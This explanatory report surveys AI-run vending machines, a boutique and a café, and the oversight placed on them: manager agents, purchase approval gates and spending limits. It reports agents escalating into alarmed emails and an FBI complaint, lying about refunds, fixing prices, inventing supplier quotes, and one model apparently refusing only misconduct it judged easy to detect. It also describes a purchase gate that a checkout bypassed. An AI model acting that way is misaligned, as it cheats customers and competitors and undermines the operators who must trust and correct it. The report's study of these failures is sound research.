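# Manager agents and human approval gates in real AI-run shops

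## What are AI-run shops, and what do escalation and oversight mean in them?

An AI-run shop is a real business, with stock, prices and paying customers, in which a language model makes the decisions a human shopkeeper would normally make. An early example, in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic in early 2025, was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's partner in the trial, a startup called Andon Labs, has since helped to set up similar machines in other offices and in a newspaper's newsroom, and has opened a boutique and a café of its own. The operators added checks on the AI, such as a second AI with authority over the first, human approval of purchases, and spending limits. It is hard to tell whether these checks made the AI behave more calmly or only moved the problems elsewhere, largely because most of the evidence comes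 from operators' descriptions of their own single deployments.

### How a shopkeeper agent works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and gives it tools, so that it can act over days or months as well as answer questions. A tool is an action, such as searching the web or changing a price, that the model requests in writing and ordinary software carries out. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest version of an agent as a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools based on its objective and the results of earlier calls. A shopkeeper agent is one that deals with a shop's customers, stock and prices.

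The agent in Anthropic's office, nicknamed Claudius, was an instance of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic, it could search the web, write emails, keep notes, change prices in the checkout system and talk to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. One employee's request for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, illustrates the loop. The program adds the employee's Slack message to the model's input. The model calls for a web search, and the program runs it and adds the results, which include sellers of Dutch groceries. On later turns the model can write to a supplier, enter a price, record the order in its notes and answer the employee. An agent can also act without a customer's prompting. Business Today (2026) reports that the café's agent has a 30-minute operating cycle.

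A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window. Months of messages and orders do not fit, which is why Claudius needed a tool for notes. An agent has to write down what it will need later and look it up at the right moment. Even a rule that the agent wrote itself has no effect if it has dropped out of the window and the agent does not look it up. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent that manages the San Francisco boutique, had forgotten a policy it wrote itself when it dealt with a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The policy may have dropped out of Luna's context window without Luna looking it up, though forgetting can have other causes.

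The context window also holds the agent's own earlier messages, which influence what the model writes next. When two agents write to each other for hours, most of each agent's input is text the two of them wrote.

None of these agents can do physical work, so people do it for them. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge at the Anthropic office when Claudius emailed for help. They also acted as its wholesaler, though this was not apparent to the agent, whose email tool could not reach the outside world. At the boutique, attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna chose the two workers but Andon Labs formally employs them. When the startup's co-founder Lukas Petersson says that such shops have no human "decision-makers",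 he means that people don't make the choices, but they still do much of the work. Someone who has to fetch an absurd order can question it, so a real shop has a little oversight even before an operator designs any.

### The deployments, in order

Project Vend is a joint experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs. Phase one ran in early 2025 with Claudius working alone, and Anthropic published its account that June. By August, Andon Labs had installed seven machines at AI companies and related businesses, with more than 500 human users, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

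Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published on 18 December, covers phase two. Claudius now ran on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) and had better tools and an AI manager. It also had a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. The two phases have no clean boundary because the operators kept changing the setup.

From mid-November 2025, reporters at the Wall Street Journal also had a machine, which was on loan from Anthropic according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). Anthropic wanted the reporters to attack the setups from both phases somewhere it did not control. Futurism reports that the trial lasted three weeks.

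The two public premises opened in April 2026. Andon Market, the boutique on Union Street in San Francisco, has been trading since 10 April and runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, the shop's agent, $100,000 and a corporate card. The Andon Café in Stockholm opened on 18 April under an agent called Mona. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and gives orders to a human barista, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The evidence therefore does not come from Anthropic's models alone.

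### Who runs the shops, and what they have at stake

Andon Labs is an AI safety and research startup founded in 2023 that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Its founders, Petersson and Axel Backlund, also build simulated shops for testing models. The first was Vending-Bench. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes its successor, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year.

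The company would gain if its agents turned out to need little supervision. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, offers "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Y Combinator is also an investor in the company. Lichtenberg quotes Petersson as saying that, a year into the vending business, he did not think humans could do much better, which should be treated as a founder's claim. The company may also have a product to sell. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), it announced in September 2026 that it was opening up its platform. Barmann (2026) goes further in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* and sees no clear purpose in the boutique beyond marketing for the startup.

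Anthropic makes and sells the model behind most of these shops. It said it ran the experiment to learn how well a model can work for days or weeks without human intervention, since much of the economic value of such models depends on that. The experiment is good advertising if Claudius does well, and amusing failures do little harm to a company that wants to be known for candour about safety.

None of this makes the accounts false. Both companies published a good deal that is unflattering to them. Andon Labs also argues in its safety report for keeping a human in the loop on high-stakes actions for now, a position that is more believable because it conflicts with the company's slogan. The accounts are weak because they are selective. The operators chose which episodes to publish, and Andon Labs says it cut irrelevant messages from the conversations it reproduced.

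### Managers, gates and limits

A manager agent is a second agent with authority over the shopkeeper agent. The best-known case is Seymour Cash, the "CEO" that Anthropic and Andon Labs put over Claudius in phase two. Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents.

An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person or another agent allows it. In phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius no payment interface so that it would always have to check with a human before buying. Claudius could still research a product, quote a price and promise a delivery date without approval.

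A spending limit caps how much an agent may spend without approval, either on one order or in total. In the newsroom, according to Futurism, Claudius began with $1,000 and could place orders of up to $80 on its own. Under a per-order limit like this, small orders go straight through and larger ones wait for approval. But an agent could still spend nearly the whole balance without approval, since twelve orders of $80 come to $960. A limit on buying also doesn't stop an agent from giving away stock it already owns.

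The three can overlap. Cash told Claudius in one message that all financial decisions required the CEO's approval, which nominally made the manager a gate as well. But approval by a person is a different safeguard from approval by another language model, even if a diagram of the shop would show them in the same place.

### Two kinds of failure

Stories about these shops tend to run together two sorts of misbehaviour that have little in common beyond being funny.

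Escalation here means a response that grows out of proportion to its cause, such as alarmed messages, appeals to authorities or ever larger commitments. Companies also use the word for passing a problem up to a superior, which overseers often want agents to do, but that is not the sense used here. On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. By the next morning it was promising to deliver goods in person, in a blazer and tie, and when staff objected it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. A meltdown is escalation that ends useful work, with the agent looping, despairing or abandoning the business. This episode was not a meltdown, because Claudius went back to work afterwards. The term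 comes from the simulated shops, where Backlund and Petersson used it for loops from which agents rarely recovered.

The section on escalation in Andon Labs' safety report describes hyperbolic, grandiose language that seems to grow as models interact with themselves and with other models. In extreme cases, the agents' sense of urgency becomes so strong that they stop using their tools efficiently. This is what one would expect if the context window were the cause, but it doesn't prove that it is.

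The second kind is commercial softness, in which the agent makes concessions or buys badly. A concession is anything of value given up to a customer, such as a discount, a free item, a refund or store credit. In phase one, Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers by one employee's estimate. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Anthropic suspects that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

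A friendly request is enough to trigger softness, whereas escalation more often starts with something the agent sees as a setback or contradiction. Softness shows up in the accounts, while escalation may cost no money and leave a trace only in the message logs. One can also lead to the other. Andon Labs describes an agent that ran a "Happy Hour" and softly agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a question about the finances, the agent sent Andon Labs an "urgent financial alert" that reported costs of about $493,000 against revenue of $40 and asked whether to revise the orders. An overseer who judged messages by their tone would have faulted the alert instead of the sale, but the alert is hard to call disproportionate, and the agent was right to ask for guidance.

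Anthropic introduced an AI manager, Seymour Cash, mainly to make Claudius less lenient. It wanted to put more pressure on Claudius to perform, to set concrete business goals, and to fix faults from phase one. The faults it names are indiscriminate discounts and too many free items, not alarmed emails or imaginary colleagues. Reducing escalation was therefore outside the manager's assigned job. Whether Seymour Cash reduced it is still worth asking, because a manager agent adds a second source of messages to the shop, and escalation builds through messages.

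### What displacement would look like

Displacement occurs when a check reduces the behaviour it covers while a harmful behaviour it does not cover rises or persists. For example, if an operator forbids discounts, they might fall from $200 a week to $50 while store credit, which the rule does not mention, rises from $20 to $150. An operator who looked only at discounts would see a weekly saving of $150, but total concessions would have fallen only from $220 to $200, a saving of $20.

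Escalation has no common unit of this kind, since a threat to a supplier can't be added to an hour of overheated talk between two agents. One can instead look at how often such messages occur, who receives them and whether the agent keeps doing its job. A check could also plausibly shift escalation from one place to another. A gate makes an agent wait, and an agent may treat an unexplained wait as a crisis. If the gate covers purchases but not messages, the agent can still write to everyone about the crisis. A manager agent could calm such an agent or reply with equally heated messages.

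A rise in behaviour that a check doesn't cover is much stronger evidence of displacement than its mere persistence. If a purchase gate stops foolish orders while alarmed emails continue at their old rate, the gate doesn't cover the emails, but it hasn't displaced behaviour into them either. Even a rise can't be attributed to the check without a comparison. One possible comparison is with simulated shops that run with no manager and no human approval, but their customers and suppliers are also software. The other is with the same shop before the check was introduced, but in Project Vend the models, instructions and tools changed over the same months as the oversight.

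## What do agents do in simulated shops that nobody supervises?

In an unsupervised simulated run, an agent runs an imitation business with no manager and no human approval. Early in 2025, every model that Andon Labs tested this way had runs that failed, some of them ending in threats and despair. By 2026 the best models could trade through a whole simulated year, and people worried instead that they lied and fixed prices to make more money. The simulated agents still had no supervisor, so if the real shops grew calmer over the same period, their managers and approval gates can't be the only reason.

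### The first Vending-Bench

In Vending-Bench, a simulation Backlund and Petersson released in February 2025, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep one vending machine in place. It can search the web, read and write emails, check its money and storeroom, and keep notes. It can't operate the machine directly, so it gives written instructions to a second agent that stocks the slots, sets prices and collects the cash. The second agent stands in for a human worker and has no authority over the first.

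The agent gets stock by finding wholesalers on the web and emailing them. A separate model, GPT-4o, writes the replies from facts about the real firms, and the goods arrive a few days later. A formula simulates customers by adjusting each day's sales for price, weather, season and the variety on offer. This leaves out much of what went wrong at Anthropic's office. Nobody can ask the agent for a discount, so the test could hardly reveal the softness towards customers that cost Claudius money.

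Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it by net worth, which is the sum of cash in hand, cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. For comparison, one person with no preparation played the agent's part for five hours through a chat window.

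| Operator | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 | 67 (whole run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 65 | 71 |
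| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 108 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 118 | 25 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average net worth was more than two and a half times the human's, but it sold nothing in one of its runs, as did five other models. The averages also overstate the leading models' success because they count unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than the $500 it began with. In Sonnet's richest run, much of the wealth was unsold stock, because it kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storeroom. The single human run can't show how badly people might do, though the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

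### How a $2 fee became a report to the FBI

The best-known breakdown happened in the shortest of Sonnet's five runs, which covered about 18 simulated days. It began when the agent assumed that an order had already arrived. Wholesalers in the simulation confirm each order with an expected arrival date, but the goods may not arrive until later that day. The agent told its helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported errors because there was nothing to stock.

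The agent also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without a sale. The real condition was ten days without paying the fee, and the agent still had nearly all of its $500. Thinking the deadline was close, it searched the web for emergency procedures and for a chief executive to contact. It emailed an imaginary executive team about the business's imminent collapse. About fifty messages later, it sent formal notice that the business was closing.

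In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview with both founders, Petersson says that the simulation gave the agent no way to close its business, so the $2 fee kept leaving its account. Believing that it had closed the business, the agent wrote to "all departments" about unauthorised charges, which would have been a fair complaint if the business had been closed. About fifty messages later, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

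The FBI never answered the agent. The simulation produced replies from wholesalers, but Petersson says that Andon Labs had not programmed any way for the FBI to respond. He recalls that the agent's messages then turned existential, with bursts of capitals. In the log that he and Backlund published, however, the agent was sending alarmed emails with words in capitals to the imaginary executives well before it wrote to the FBI. The lack of a reply can't have started the escalation, though it may have prolonged it.

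The agent received only an automatic reminder to continue its mission by using its tools, which the program sent whenever the model wrote text without calling a tool. The agent replied that there was no mission, because the business was dead and its assets now belonged to the FBI. After more reminders, it wrote an imitation of a federal crime database entry that listed attempts to continue the mission among the offences. It then declared the business impossible under the laws of physics. The run ended at message 1,076 with a blank reply.

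The money involved was trivial. The agent counted $24 stolen and $476 left, which is also the lowest net worth in Sonnet's row of the table. An owner who looked only at the accounts would have seen twelve ordinary fees and no sales. A spending limit would not have helped, since none of the emails bought anything. A person reading the agent's mail might have settled the matter with one sentence about the delivery, but probably only early on, because by the end the agent was treating every message as further evidence of a crime.

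Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but went wrong in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before its order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier every day, cut its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over goods that had cost $272.50. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting balance. o3-mini began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. This ended useful work as completely as the FBI incident had, but without any alarm.

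A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, begged for something to do and began narrating its situation as a gloomy story. Then it found the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

### Was a full context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not by itself explain the agents' decline. These agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of their history. If a full context window caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped at around the time the window filled, but the correlation between the two dates across nine models was only 0.17. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before.

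That correlation is weak mostly because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 but whose window filled only on day 111. Without that model, the correlation across the remaining eight is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and lowest results are identical to the cent, which suggests that they come from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full windows caused sales to stop, because a model that writes less per simulated day will both fill its window later and stop selling later. But the published figures don't rule out full windows as the cause.

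Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and the agents with more history did worse. Backlund emphasised this result much more in the later interview than the paper had. He said that very full context windows "crashed the models, sort of", and called this almost the main takeaway of the first benchmark. He added that laboratories were not yet training their models for long contexts.

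The two accounts may be easier to reconcile if the content of the window matters more than its length. By the time Sonnet wrote to the FBI, its own alarmed emails and repeated $2 charges made up much of what it could see. One of the podcast's hosts similarly suggested that seeing the same failed attempt to quit dozens of times would throw a model into chaos. Nobody has tested this idea in these shops.

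### Surviving the year

Andon Labs' successor test, Vending-Bench 2, is harder. According to Epoch AI, suppliers can be adversarial, deliveries can come late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Each model runs the simulated year five times, and its score is the average final bank balance. The agent still has no manager, and nobody approves its purchases. Backlund told Latent Space that earlier models "crashed out earlier", while current ones survive the full year "all the time".

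Agents that stay in business for the simulated year still finish with far less money than Andon Labs thinks a person could make. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives year-end balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, though no person has played the year to check. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, Petersson ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, did worse than Opus 4.7. The talk did not cover Claude Opus 5, which Andon Labs tested later.

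Tests by other groups show that many current models still fail. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AHABENCH*, ran ten models five times each in a simulated vending business with refund claims, phishing, machine faults and late deliveries. A run ended early if the business lost $500 or went 20 days without a successful order. Of the 50 runs, 28 reached the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 finished all their runs, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished none, usually because they went bankrupt.

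In other runs, the agent gradually ordered less stock or stopped ordering altogether. Hy3 Preview made an average profit of $1,555, but four of its five runs ended early because it had stopped ordering. In a version of the test without incidents, Kimi K2.6 earned $5.89 a day over the first three months and $2.86 a day over the last three, as it waited more and stocked less. Simple programs can stall too. The best of three fixed scripts that Cheng and colleagues tried made a good profit in the version without incidents, then stopped ordering after 101 days on average.

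GPT-4o is the only model that took both this test and the original Vending-Bench. It failed all five runs in a simulator where several newer models always finished. This suggests that models have improved and that the redesigned software of Vending-Bench 2 does not explain the whole change. But progress is uneven, since DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro also failed despite being much newer than GPT-4o.

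*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a larger task, in which one agent runs 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 days. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and pays 35 yuan for each visit to a machine. Shi and colleagues modelled demand on six months of sales records from a real vending company. They ran five models three times each, and all 15 runs ended with more money than they started with. A conventional stock-control program with fixed rules finished with about 211,000 yuan, and only GPT-6.1 Sol beat it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 103,000 yuan, and its machines stood empty on a quarter of site-days, often while the warehouse had the products in stock.

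Shi and colleagues describe the failures of a mediocre manager. GLM-5.3-Flash sent four impossible restocking instructions on day 163, corrected them, and sent the same four again on day 168. Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites while an order was still on its way, and the system rejected all 49 of its instructions because the warehouse lacked the goods. The agent had planned poorly, but it then ended the day and waited for the delivery. Backlund and Petersson thought a person in Sonnet's place would also have waited.

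Neither group designed its test to catch escalation. The *AutoVend* agent has no email tool, so it could not threaten anyone. In *AHABENCH*, each decision starts from a fresh request with at most eight summaries of recent steps, so an agent's alarm has little chance to build up in the context window. The evidence that escalation fell therefore comes mostly from Andon Labs, whose agents used to break down within weeks or months and now last the year. No one has published a rate of alarmed messages for successive generations of models. The change is still large, and it happened without a manager agent or an approval gate. The long-context training that Backlund mentioned is one plausible reason. If an agent in a real shop with checks becomes calmer, this trend could be part of the reason.

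### Lying and price-fixing for profit

Before releases of new models, Andon Labs used to ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether the logs of the models' simulated runs contained anything worth tweeting. According to Petersson, the logs never really did until Claude Opus 4.6. This check for misconduct was casual, so earlier models may have done more of it than anyone noticed.

The episode that caught the founders' attention began when a simulated customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, according to TechRadar. In its reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself before it acts, Opus 4.6 weighed honesty against the cost and considered skipping the refund because every dollar mattered. It told the customer it would pay but never did. Unlike Claudius, which had given money away to please people, Opus 4.6 kept money it owed. It also showed no alarm, so this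 was not escalation either.

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in the same market, each with its own machine, and lets them email one another. There, Opus 4.6 arranged with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Petersson recalls that Claude Code's summary listed about ten lies and a hundred instances of price-fixing, though a language model produced those counts. He says Opus 4.7 behaved about the same.

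Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a clear increase in aggression. In one case the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, dictated the competitor's prices and threatened to cut off its supply. The founders discuss this in the interview, but a confidentiality agreement limited them to what the card had made public.

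Petersson told Latent Space that OpenAI's and Google's models almost never behaved this way. He based this on roughly ten runs per model and cautioned that OpenAI's models might be doing the same things and hiding them better. He finds lies mostly by reading a model's reasoning, which outsiders can't read in full for every model. That caveat applies less to cartels, because an agent has to propose one in an email that the testers can read.

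More recent results complicate his remark. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena test of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and behaved worse by most counts. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces, against two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. It recognised at one point that price-fixing could break American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar deals.

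As the models changed, the trouble they caused in these simulations shifted from writing letters to the FBI to forming cartels. The simulations had no check that could have pushed the agents from one kind of trouble to the other.

The founders have given somewhat inconsistent accounts of how far the task invites misconduct. In his talk, Petersson stressed that nobody prompts the agents to collude or deceive, and that the environment merely makes it profitable, as real life does. Yet he told Latent Space that the agents' conduct changes with their instructions. Agents told that only ethics would count stopped misbehaving, those told to put profit above everything became aggressive, and those given instructions in between behaved in between. If so, the goal an operator writes for an agent may matter as much as any check on its spending.

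Training matters too. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, which Petersson links to Anthropic's removal of some training in business skills. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that when the model turned down a chance to collude, it reasoned that the deal was risky and probably against the rules, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 decided which acts to refuse by how easily someone could detect them. If that is right, such an agent would follow the rules where it expected someone to check, and it could learn from a purchase gate where that was. Some of the reasoning also shows both models treating their customers as simulated,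 so it is hard to know how they would treat real ones.

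## Which checks did each real shop have, and who operated them?

People could stop or correct the agent in all of these deployments, though at different points and with different amounts of effort, so none of the real shops shows what an agent does unsupervised. The earliest shop, in Anthropic's office, had some of the strictest checks, because its agent could not email the outside world and its orders went to Andon Labs' own staff. The least restricted agent was Bengt, an assistant in Andon Labs' own office with no limits on email or spending, but the founders say they watched it closely.

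In the table, "not stated" marks a point that the operators and reporters named below leave open.

| Deployment | Model | Money at risk | Who approved purchases | Who saw messages before they went out | Spending limit | Manager agent | Monitoring after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | No formal step stated; orders went to Andon Labs, acting as wholesaler | Emails could not leave the experiment; Slack not stated | Not stated | None | Anthropic read the agent's notes; routine not stated |
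| Anthropic's offices, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Not stated | A person, before every purchase | Not stated | Not stated | Seymour Cash | Founders skimmed logs; models sometimes helped |
| Andon Labs' seven machines, August 2025 | Six models | Not stated | A person made the final purchase | A person reviewed at least one email; Slack not stated | Not stated | At one site | Staff, oversight agents and later log analysis |
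| Newsroom, first version | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | $1,000 starting balance | A columnist | Not stated | Not stated | None | Camera; log reading not stated |
| Newsroom, second version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same $1,000 balance | Nobody up to $80; above that, not stated | Not stated | $80 per order | Seymour Cash | Camera; columnist could read the agents' private chat |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 budget | Andon Labs' operations team, for significant purchases | Not stated | $100,000 in total | None reported above Luna | Team flagged faults; method not stated |
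| Andon Café | Google Gemini | Original budget not stated; under $5,000 left in May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None reported above Mona | Not stated |
| Bengt (office agent) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated | Founders watched "quite closely" |

The row for the seven machines probably overlaps with the rows for Anthropic's offices. Andon Labs anonymised the sites in its safety report. The business name doesn't identify them either, because Claudius named its shop at Anthropic "Vendings and Stuff" and an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, used the same name.

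### How the four kinds of check work

The simplest check is to leave out a tool, since nobody can talk an agent into using one it doesn't have. Claudius had no way to send real email in phase one, so none of its messages to Anthropic's security team could leave the experiment. But Claudius could still write to customers on Slack, and Anthropic reports that for a time it told them to pay into a Venmo account it had made up.

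In phase two, Anthropic created its approval gate by giving the agent no way to pay, so the agent had to go to a person who could. An attentive person can stop a bad order that no rule anticipated, but the agent has to wait for a response. Andon Labs processed refunds by hand, and once, when its staff were slow to respond, a manager agent treated the delay as a catastrophe.

An approval gate works only if the software makes the purchase wait for approval. By the spring of 2026, Claudius and Seymour Cash could order from Amazon by operating a computer. Backlund told Latent Space that Cash once instructed Claudius not to make a purchase, but Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't see the message until the checkout was finished. Cash had authority over Claudius, but its instruction was only a chat message and didn't pause the checkout.

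Software can enforce a spending limit without anyone's attention, but the limit will allow a foolish $70 order as readily as a sensible one. Some limits may only be instructions. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna's only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Unless the bank would decline the card at $100,000, the limit depends on Luna tracking its own spending. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Petersson has said that earlier vending agents kept buying because they didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy, and that Luna understands its finances better.

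An operator who reads the logs later can repair the damage or change the setup before the agent tries again, but can't stop the original action. This is true even if a monitoring program raises an alert within seconds, unless the agent has to wait for the result.

### Supervision in Anthropic's offices

Backlund says the first version of Project Vend used almost exactly the same code as Vending-Bench, with the simulated parts swapped out, and Petersson says the work took about three days. Andon Labs' staff, who played the wholesaler, could question any order before they bought the goods, so phase one was supervised even without a manager or a formal approval step. They don't seem to have been very strict, since Anthropic's account mentions no order that they refused, and Claudius got the metal cubes it later sold at a loss.

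Besides adding the purchase gate, Anthropic changed Claudius's tools in phase two to make some mistakes less likely. Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item. It could also send customers a payment link and collect the money before ordering, which put less of the shop's money at risk. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and counts this among its most effective changes. But Anthropic added no new filters against customers who tried to manipulate the agent. The strictest check applied when money left the shop, and Claudius could still make promises to customers in conversation.

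The Amazon orders show that Anthropic and Andon Labs later loosened this arrangement so that a person no longer handles every payment. The founders did not say in the interview whether anyone still approves those orders before they are placed.

### A manager and looser approval in the newsroom

At the Wall Street Journal, the columnist Joanna Stern did most of the human work. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) explains that she had to approve every purchase in the first version. She also received deliveries, stocked the machine and recorded what was in it. The machine had no locks or sensors and relied on customers' honesty, so she bolted a security camera to the top.

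After a week, the newsroom moved to the second version. Claudius now ran on a newer model, had Seymour Cash as its manager, and could place orders of up to $80 without human approval. Any later change in its behavior could have come from the model, the manager, the looser approval gate or the reporters' growing skill at manipulating it. These all changed within a few weeks in a single trial, so their effects can't be separated.

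The second version also differed from the phase-two shop it was meant to reproduce. In Anthropic's offices, a person still checked every purchase Claudius made under Cash, but in the newsroom a $60 order needed no human approval. The newsroom results are therefore better evidence about an AI manager with weak human approval than about the two checks together.

Unlike most customers, Stern could read the private chat in which Claudius and its manager, Cash, discussed the business. It seems unlikely that a person reviewed Claudius's replies before they reached the newsroom. In one exchange that the newspaper printed, Stern asked for beef sticks at 11:27 and Claudius answered within the same minute. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told Stern that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the models Claude's users get.

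### The boutique and the café

Luna has more ways to act than Claudius had in phase one. In RetailWire, Tom Ryan lists a corporate card, a phone number, email, internet access and the shop's security cameras. Petersson told USA Today that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease, which he and Backlund had to sign. But Moneywise, which quotes him, reports that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. These statements are hard to reconcile unless "significant" means very large, and Andon Labs has not given a figure.

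The lease, which people decided on, was also the shop's largest financial commitment. Three years at $7,500 a month come to $270,000, more than twice the budget the founders gave Luna. By comparison, Good Morning America reported early on that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and brought in $2,000.

As far as the reporting shows, only people oversee Luna and Mona, the lead agents at the boutique and the café, with no AI manager above them. Fortune (2026) describes each lead agent as acting as chief executive over sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. This is the position that Seymour Cash held over Claudius in phase two.

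The café is the least documented of the shops. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona negotiated supplier contracts, hired staff and managed purchasing. Daily Sabah reports sales of more than $5,700 since the café opened in mid-April. Neither account makes clear whether a person had to approve Mona's orders. The founders told Latent Space that the agent bought a large quantity of tomatoes two weeks before opening and they all rotted. Perhaps nobody had to approve the order, or somebody approved it without considering the opening date.

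Outside institutions can also impose checks. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity system. The agent would presumably need a person to log in to a site that does. Willison argues that operators should review any outgoing action that affects other people, and he writes as if the café had no such review. But he relied on what Andon Labs had published, so his account is weaker evidence that review was absent than a statement from the company would be.

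### Bengt, the office agent

Andon Labs could give Bengt a lot of freedom because it didn't need another company's permission. Petersson says most of the big AI laboratories now have a vending machine with a Claudius, but they move slowly, and their bureaucracy can make it impossible to add something like a camera. Andon Labs therefore extended the same agent for its own office, giving Bengt unlimited email and spending, internet access, a phone number, a camera and a terminal for running code. Petersson added that the staff monitored it closely and made sure it did nothing bad.

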